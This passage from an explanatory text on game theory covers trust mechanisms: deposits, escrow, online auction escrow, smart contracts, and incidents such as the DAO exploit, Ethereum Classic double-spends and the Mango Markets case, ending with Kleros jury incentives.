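| **60%** | 40% | 5 | 0 |

In the last case, the players would do better if they both defected and got 1 point each. Deposits are worth having only if a cheater is more than twice as likely as an honest player to lose the deposit.

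The holder of the deposits may also steal them. Suppose he earns 0.5 points a round in fees and holds two deposits of 1 point each. If customers would stop using him after a theft, he stays honest when 0.5δ ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 2, which requires a δ of at least 0.8. A mediator with the same income who was offered a bribe of 1 point needed a δ of only 2/3. Larger deposits are better at deterring players from cheating, but they also give the holder more to gain from theft.

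In *escrow*, a third party holds the things the players are trading. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit an exchange of parcels in which each player starts with 1 point, and sending a parcel costs the sender 1 point and gives the receiver 2. An escrow agent collects both parcels and forwards them only if both arrive. A player who sends his parcel ends with 2 points if the other player also sends one. Otherwise he gets his parcel back and ends with 1. A player who sends nothing always ends with 1. Sending is therefore never worse than not sending and sometimes better, as delegating to a mediator was. The players don't need to put down a separate deposit, because each parcel serves as one.

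Sales are harder, because the agent usually holds only the money. *Building trust in online auction markets through an economic incentive mechanism* (Ba, Whinston and Zhang, 2002) describes how online escrow works. The buyer pays the agent, the agent tells the seller to ship, and the agent releases the money when the buyer reports that satisfactory goods have arrived. The seller can no longer take the money and send nothing. But a buyer can keep the goods and get the money back by reporting that nothing came, and a seller can send something worthless. The agent never sees what was in the box, so he must decide whom to believe. Ba and colleagues found escrow useful for large sales but too slow and inconvenient for small ones. Some buyers have also lost their money to fake escrow websites.

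### Contracts that code carries out

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its instructions. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can change the entries. Anyone can read the program before paying into it. If two people want to exchange digital currencies, a contract can collect both sums and either swap them or return them. It replaces the agent with the parcels, and nobody can steal the money as long as the code and the ledger work as intended.

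However, a contract can't detect whether a parcel has arrived. The documentation for Solidity, the main programming language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, includes an example that tries to do without a judge. For an item that costs 1, the buyer and the seller each lock up 2. All the money stays locked until the buyer confirms delivery, when he gets 1 back and the seller gets 3, his deposit plus the price.

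An honest buyer has good reason to confirm, since refusing would lose him another point. But a selfish buyer who received an empty box would also confirm, to avoid losing that point. A selfish seller who expects this ships nothing and collects the 3. The seller's deposit is twice the price, but it deters him only if he thinks a cheated buyer would give up a point to punish him. Judging by how victims behaved in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, many people would, but the contract cannot guarantee it.

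The code may contain mistakes. In 2016 thousands of people invested in The DAO, a fund written as a smart contract on Ethereum. The program sent out withdrawals before it updated the investor's balance. In June someone used this flaw to withdraw against the same balance repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $50 million. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so it was unclear whether the attacker had broken those terms.

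In July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted new software that returned the money to the investors. They treated the withdrawals as theft, even though the code allowed them. Their decision showed that the ledger was permanent only as long as enough people wanted it to be. A minority refused the change and continued the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. That ledger was easier to attack because fewer computers protected it. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained control of most of the computing power behind it, rewrote recent entries and spent the same coins twice.

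Contracts that depend on outside events have another weak point, because someone must report those events to them. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a little-traded token on Mango Markets, a lending platform that ran on smart contracts. The program used the inflated price and let Eisenberg borrow about $110 million against tokens worth far less. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. A federal judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, partly because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to a platform that lent money automatically.

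Some contracts pay people to judge what happened. Kleros, a service on Ethereum, draws jurors at random from volunteers who have put down deposits. Jurors who vote with the minority lose part of their deposit to the majority, so they gain by voting as they expect the others to vote. This gives them a reason to study the evidence if they expect the others to study it, but also a reason to side with the buyer every time if they expect the others to do that.
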